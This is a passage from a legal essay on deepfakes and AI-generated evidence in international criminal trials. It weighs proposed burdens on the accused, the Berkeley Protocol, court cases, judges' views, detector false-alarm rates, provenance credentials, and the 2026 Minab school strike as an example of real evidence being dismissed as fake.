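Dashti would make the accused give reasons before the judges examine a video more closely. The obvious objection is that the Rome Statute protects the accused from "any onus of rebuttal", and on a strict reading this requirement is a small onus.

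Dashti replies that the judges would be deciding only whether to review an item, without deciding anything about guilt. The accused has to point to a problem, not prove that the video is fake. If he fails, that doesn't make the video reliable, and the Prosecutor still has to prove the case. The same requirement applies to the Prosecutor when she challenges a defence video. This last point is the weakest, because the burden of proof in a criminal trial is supposed to be unequal, and equal treatment can't justify a duty that the accused shouldn't have.

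Dashti also compares his threshold with rule 79 of the Court's procedural rules, under which the defence must give notice if it plans to raise an alibi. The notice gives the Prosecutor time to check the alibi, and lawyers don't usually think that it makes the accused prove his innocence. Dashti concedes that the comparison is limited, since an alibi is a defence and synthetic doubt concerns a piece of evidence.

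Two further differences make Dashti's threshold harder on the accused than Rule 79. An accused with an alibi knows where he was, but he may know nothing about how someone made a video of him. Under Rule 79, a defence team that fails to give notice may still raise the alibi and present evidence for it, whereas a team that fails to give a specific reason under Dashti's scheme loses the enhanced review.

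Koenig's innocent defendant is a good test. Suppose a forger has put the defendant's face on the killer in a real video. The defendant knows the video is false, but he can say only that he wasn't there. A witness might support this alibi, but it doesn't identify any flaw in the file. Dashti's list of reasons includes contextual information about the source, but it isn't clear whether Dashti would accept the defendant's own account of where he was. He should, because a sworn statement from the person in the video is specific to that video, and if a guilty man made the same statement, the only result would be closer scrutiny of the evidence against him.

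Much also depends on what the defence can see. A lawyer who has only a compressed copy of a video, for example, can't say much about its metadata. De Arcos Tejerizo (2023) warns in *Digital Evidence and Fair Trial Rights at the International Criminal Court* that problems with digital evidence may lead judges to misjudge its value and may disadvantage one party. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Fairness, Equality and Diversity in Open Source Investigations* (2023) includes a piece on the difficulties defence lawyers face at the ICC, including poor access to evidence and too few resources to analyse and counter it.

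Dashti anticipates this, and would lower the threshold when the Prosecutor or a platform controls the relevant material. He would also have the judges consider ordering disclosure before they reject an objection as too vague. He accepts that requiring the accused to produce an expert before the judges will consider an objection would come close to breaching the Statute. The better view is that his threshold doesn't shift the burden of proof if these protections apply, but without them it could do so in practice, particularly in a case that rests on one video. The Statute also lets the judges ask for any evidence they consider necessary to establish the truth, so they could examine a suspicious video even if the accused had given them no reason to.

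## How the essay's safeguards have fared in courts and investigations, 2020 to 2026

Around August 2026, Dashti wrote that no ICC chamber had decided a fully developed objection that evidence was made or altered with AI. Koenig's safeguards have therefore never been fully tested in the court she was writing about, though they have been partly tested elsewhere. Much of the training she asked for now exists.

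### Training for investigators and judges

In a footnote, Koenig mentions a forthcoming international protocol on open source investigations. It came out in 2020 as the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, produced by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) with Koenig's centre at Berkeley. Her essay sets out two checks, one of the source and one of the content, while the Protocol has a longer procedure that begins with saving the evidence properly.

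Investigators collecting material that may be used in court should at least record the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. Ideally they also save the video file, its metadata, any relevant comments, and a record of who collected it and from which computer. They calculate a hash when they collect the material, keep one copy untouched and analyze another.

Source analysis is one of the three parts of verification. Investigators try to trace the video to whoever made or first posted it. They can claim only to have the earliest copy they found online, because an earlier one may have disappeared or circulated in private messages. They also read the source's other posts and look for ties to a party in the conflict, including who pays the source. These checks address the source's motives, which Koenig's source check left out.

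In technical analysis, investigators examine the file for signs of alteration. Platforms often re-encode what people upload, so the metadata may describe the platform's copy and not the original. Content analysis covers what the video shows, including the place and time. Investigators then check whether the results of both analyses are consistent with each other and with the source analysis. The Berkeley Protocol leaves identifying people by their face or gait to forensic experts, who would have been useful in identifying the gunman in the Benghazi mosque video.

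Koenig also helped write the guidance for judges that her essay lacks. She and nine others wrote *Evaluating digital open source imagery* (McDermott Rees, Murray and colleagues, 2024), a guide for judges and fact-finders that covers authenticity, metadata, source, location and time, and explains the common techniques for checking each. Three of them introduced it in a post with the same title (Vazquez Llorente, Zarmsky and Murray, 2024). They write that online imagery should complement traditional evidence, not replace it, and that even inauthentic imagery may have value as evidence. A forged execution video, for example, could help show that someone tried to frame the accused.

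The methods can work even when nobody knows the source. Zarmsky, Koenig and McDermott (2024), in *Open-source imagery is transforming investigations of international crimes*, describe an anonymous video of the killing of two women and two children in Cameroon. BBC journalists verified the video from its contents, and it later helped to convict the perpetrators.

### Checks that assume a real person and a real event

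The Protocol dates from before people could generate a realistic scene by typing a sentence. In December 2025, Rewald, Simon and colleagues argued in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* that the Protocol's three-part check assumes there is a human source whose credibility investigators can assess, and that they can link the video to a physical event.

Investigators have relied on signs that used to take a forger a long time to fake, such as an account with a consistent history. Someone with cheap AI tools can now invent a person with years of plausible details. That invented person could pass Koenig's test of searching social media for signs that a source spends time in the right place. Platform records showing that the account and its posts are old probably still help, though a forger could buy or steal such an account.

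The content checks have weakened too. A fully generated scene has no original for a reverse image search to find. Its maker can start from photographs of a real street and calculate the shadows with the same formula an investigator would use. If the video matches the satellite images and the position of the sun, investigators know that it is consistent with that place and time, but not whether anyone filmed it there.

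Rewald and colleagues suggest that evidence affected by AI should come with a "chain of generation", a record of details such as the model, prompts and training data. This makes sense for a party that openly used AI to sharpen a blurred satellite image, but it will do little against forgers, who won't disclose their prompts. A more useful suggestion is that experts could review a video's provenance before the people deciding the case watch it, since a vivid fake may keep influencing viewers who know it is fake.

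They want to keep the Protocol. They still consider its advice on scepticism, chain of custody and, above all, corroboration sound, but they warn investigators not to demand so much corroboration that good evidence goes unused.

### Corroboration in court

Corroboration has the best record of Koenig's safeguards so far, although courts have mostly applied it to fairly easy cases. *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (McDermott, Queener and Simon, 2024) describes a 2022 mock hearing about a video of an airstrike in Yemen. The defence objected that the video's source was unknown, its metadata was missing and someone had spliced two clips together. The judge accepted that the video had weaknesses but held that other evidence, including online footage and a statement from a doctor who had treated the patients, could establish its authenticity. The video had also appeared online too soon after the strike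 for anyone to have altered it in a sophisticated way.

A Dutch appeal court heard a similar argument about timing in a war crimes case. A police investigator explained that the videos had reached YouTube on or shortly after the day of the events, which limited the opportunity to manipulate them. The court found the video evidence reliable. The argument still holds for old footage, but it is much weaker for recent footage because a forger can now make a clip in minutes or prepare one before an attack.

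The ICC has come closest to the problem in a footnote to its June 2024 judgment against Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu. According to *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026), the defence challenged the authenticity and integrity of several videos that nobody had formally authenticated. The judges still relied on them, for four reasons. A witness recognised where some of them were filmed, and a geolocation expert independently identified the same likely locations. Another expert used metadata to establish when the files were last modified. Other videos that had been authenticated also showed similar scenes.

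The last reason seems the strongest, because a forger would gain little by inventing a scene that genuine footage already shows. The other three concern place and time, so they wouldn't expose a face swap. That didn't matter here, because the occupation of Timbuktu ended in early 2013, years before face-swapping programs spread online.

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights considered Russia's claim that a photograph had been manipulated. Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* explains that investigators had used the photograph, from a Russian soldier's social media profile, to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks on Ukraine in 2014. Russia based its claim on the existence of two versions, one with a number on the tank behind him and one without. It also pointed to a faint halo around the soldier and suggested that the whole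 column of tanks might be copies of a single vehicle.

Russia was right that someone had edited the photograph, but the soldier himself had done it, replacing his profile picture with a version that lacked the number. In its November 2022 decision, the Grand Chamber accepted this explanation and held that Russia's remaining points showed only "potential" fakery, well short of establishing that anyone had fabricated the picture.

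The ICC could not simply copy that reasoning, because Russia was a state answering other states' claims, whereas the Rome Statute protects an accused person from having to rebut the evidence. If ICC judges rejected a defendant's objection because he hadn't established fabrication, they would come close to making him prove his innocence. They could still find, as the Grand Chamber did, that the oddity he pointed to had a convincing innocent explanation.

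Neither case involved a proven deepfake. Accusations of AI manipulation are rarer than many people expected, according to the Just Security article, which is based on a review of international and domestic cases. In one such case, Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested at his trial over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake, and the jury convicted him.

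### What ICC judges expect

McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen interviewed 12 ICC judges, 11 sitting and one recently retired, between October 2022 and March 2025. The Court normally has only 18 judges. Nine of those interviewed had heard the term "deepfake". Two of the other three first learned about deepfakes from the paperwork for the interview, which suggests that Koenig's call for awareness had not reached everyone who might have to rule on a deepfake.

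Only one judge wanted new rules of admissibility. The judges didn't expect a party to get real evidence excluded just by calling it fake. One said the test was reasonable doubt, not all doubt, and that there was no danger of judges disregarding a video because someone stood up and said "this is a deepfake". The same judge thought the ICC would be a "prime target" for manipulated material and warned against relying on a single item of evidence.

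They agreed less on who should have to prove that evidence is authentic, and when. One judge said that the party relying on a video must prove it is real. Another thought it inefficient to demand technical proof for every item and would ask for it only when there was some doubt. Several would leave much of the checking to the lawyers, whom they trusted not to submit fakes knowingly and to challenge suspicious evidence from the other side. Those checks can fail if an honest prosecutor unknowingly submits a forged video found online and the defence can't afford an expert to examine it.

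Another reason not to rely too heavily on the judges' confidence is that the interviewers reassured one of them. This judge had just read about deepfakes and seemed alarmed. The interviewers said it would be rather difficult to make a very convincing fake of the kind of video that appears in ICC trials, and the judge agreed. That exchange makes the judge's later answers weaker evidence of what judges think on their own.

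Second, the technology has advanced since the interviews. Two months after the last one, Google released Veo 3, which generates short video clips with matching speech and sound from a written prompt. The judges were also predicting their own behaviour, and none had yet faced a convincing fake.

Other courts offer some support for the view that deepfakes haven't changed everything. McDermott and her co-authors report Hausknecht's finding that lawyers in domestic trials for international crimes dispute the relevance of user-generated evidence, and what it shows about the accused's guilt, much more often than its authenticity. The ICC had a dispute of this kind in the 2025 case against Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona, where the judges wouldn't attribute Facebook messages to an account's owner without further proof that the owner had sent them. But the shortage of authenticity challenges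 is only mildly reassuring, because some defence teams may lack the money or the original files to bring one.

### Visible flaws and detection software

The clues Koenig passed on about eyes and breathing were already easy to defeat in 2019. Early face-swapping programs learned mostly from photographs, which rarely show people with their eyes closed, so their fakes seldom blinked. Forgers could fix this by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data. Current generators learn from video, in which people blink and breathe. They also process many frames together, which reduces the flicker that revealed many older fakes. Strange blinking may still expose a bad fake, but normal blinking is no evidence that a video is real.

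Compression makes footage from wars harder for software to assess. A typical detector is a neural network trained on real and fake media to detect statistical traces that generators leave behind. When someone sends a video through a messaging app or uploads it to a platform, compression removes fine detail, including many of those traces. It also leaves marks of its own, which a detector may wrongly flag as signs of forgery.

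Dashti summarises further weaknesses that Hausknecht identified in detectors. They depend on the quality of their training data, and their results are less certain for material unlike that data. Footage of international crimes is often noisy, low in resolution and in a language other than English. There is also no agreed score at which material should be classed as fake.

Even a fairly accurate deepfake detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose investigators collect 1,000 videos, of which 10 are fake, and their detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real videos. It will flag 9 fakes and about 50 real videos, so only about 15% of the flagged videos are fake. If compression raises the false alarm rate to 20%, the detector will flag 198 real videos, and the share falls to about 4%. These flags can still help investigators decide what to examine first, but they would be a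 very poor reason to throw out a video.

### Provenance credentials

Provenance credentials, such as the signed C2PA records that Dashti wants parties to preserve, offer an alternative to guessing from pixels whether a file is authentic. A camera or editing program attaches the record to a file, and anyone can later check whether the two still match and who signed the record. The record can also state that AI generated all or part of an image. Such records could prevent much of the argument over a genuine video if the judges have reason to trust the signer.

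A forger could still get a valid signature by using a camera that adds credentials to film actors or a screen playing a deepfake. Dashti treats missing credentials as ordinarily neutral, and that must be right for war footage. Many people in conflict zones can't afford devices with this technology, and most witnesses will keep using ordinary phone cameras and messaging apps. The men who filmed Werfalli's executions had no interest in helping prosecutors authenticate the videos. As of December 2025, Rewald and colleagues thought courts had not yet adequately tested whether such credentials satisfy admissibility rules.

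Specialised apps have made more progress. One of them, eyeWitness, records metadata and a hash at the moment of filming, so it helps only when the person filming has planned ahead. The Just Security article describes it as the only such tool with proof of concept in criminal trials.

### Laws against deepfakes

The law has moved some way towards what Koenig wanted, but it remains piecemeal. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't cover other deepfakes, such as a fake execution video. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines deepfakes more broadly, to include fake events. Article 50 requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose it, unless the use is personal and non-professional, and requires companies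 that provide generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. The Act as originally adopted set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Labels should help investigators filter out AI content that wasn't made to deceive. But an armed group trying to frame its enemy will leave the label off, and European regulators are unlikely to deter it.

### The school strike in Minab

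Since Koenig wrote, the most common worry about deepfakes has been that people will reject real evidence. This happened after an attack on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Mahsa Alimardani and Afsaneh Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, write that US strikes hit the school on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of freshly dug graves. Alt News (2026) found that Reuters also carried the photograph. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later verification showed it was real.

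People who dismissed the real photograph of the burials had some excuse, because many people had shared a different image that was fake, and some believed it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, investigated that image. A media forensics expert concluded that AI had generated it, and the account behind the earliest copy Full Fact could find acknowledged this. Other false claims required no AI. The German broadcaster DW had to correct claims that genuine footage from Minab showed a 2014 school attack in Pakistan.

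In the Minab case, the people who called the photograph fake were opponents of the Iranian government, and they had good reason to distrust its officials. Whoever was responsible for the strike could gain a liar's dividend from their doubts without saying anything about the photograph.

Some people also used fake or misapplied forensics to support such claims. After a strike in Tehran on 1 March, a user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed a photojournalist's pictures were AI-generated. Experts consulted by shirin anlen and Mahsa Alimardani for *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (2026) thought the heatmaps were probably fabricated. A second photographer had captured the same scene seconds later from another position. Another account analysed a *New York Times* photograph for signs of manipulation, but used a screenshot of an Instagram post that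 included the app's buttons. Its thread got more than 600,000 views.

A court should be able to handle this better than social media did. Under Dashti's proposal, an unsupported screenshot of a detector's score wouldn't be enough to trigger a closer review, and the second photographer's pictures are the kind of corroboration Koenig recommended. But Koenig's reply to the threat of coordinated fakes was that contradictory content would often be available, and the war exposed a weakness in it. The Iranian authorities had cut internet traffic to about 1% of its usual level, so most witnesses couldn't post anything. Some of their recordings may surface later, when investigators have time to look for them, but forgers will also have had more time to make fakes.

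Journalists probably still run a greater risk than lawyers of believing a fake, as Koenig thought in 2019. They have just as little time as before and face far more fakes. anlen and Alimardani report a researcher's view that the volume has exceeded what even professional newsrooms can verify. Journalists can also misread real footage. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes* describes how newsrooms and independent groups analysed footage of the October 2023 explosion at Gaza's Al-Ahli hospital, and some reached contradictory conclusions. Lawyers have time to wait for such mistakes to be corrected. There is no known case of the ICC relying on a deepfake, though a successful one would be hard to know about.

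Koenig's comparison leaves out the people in the footage. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a displaced young man from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Bluesky users accused him of being AI-generated because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on mass-produced textiles. He spent hours trying to convince strangers that he was real.
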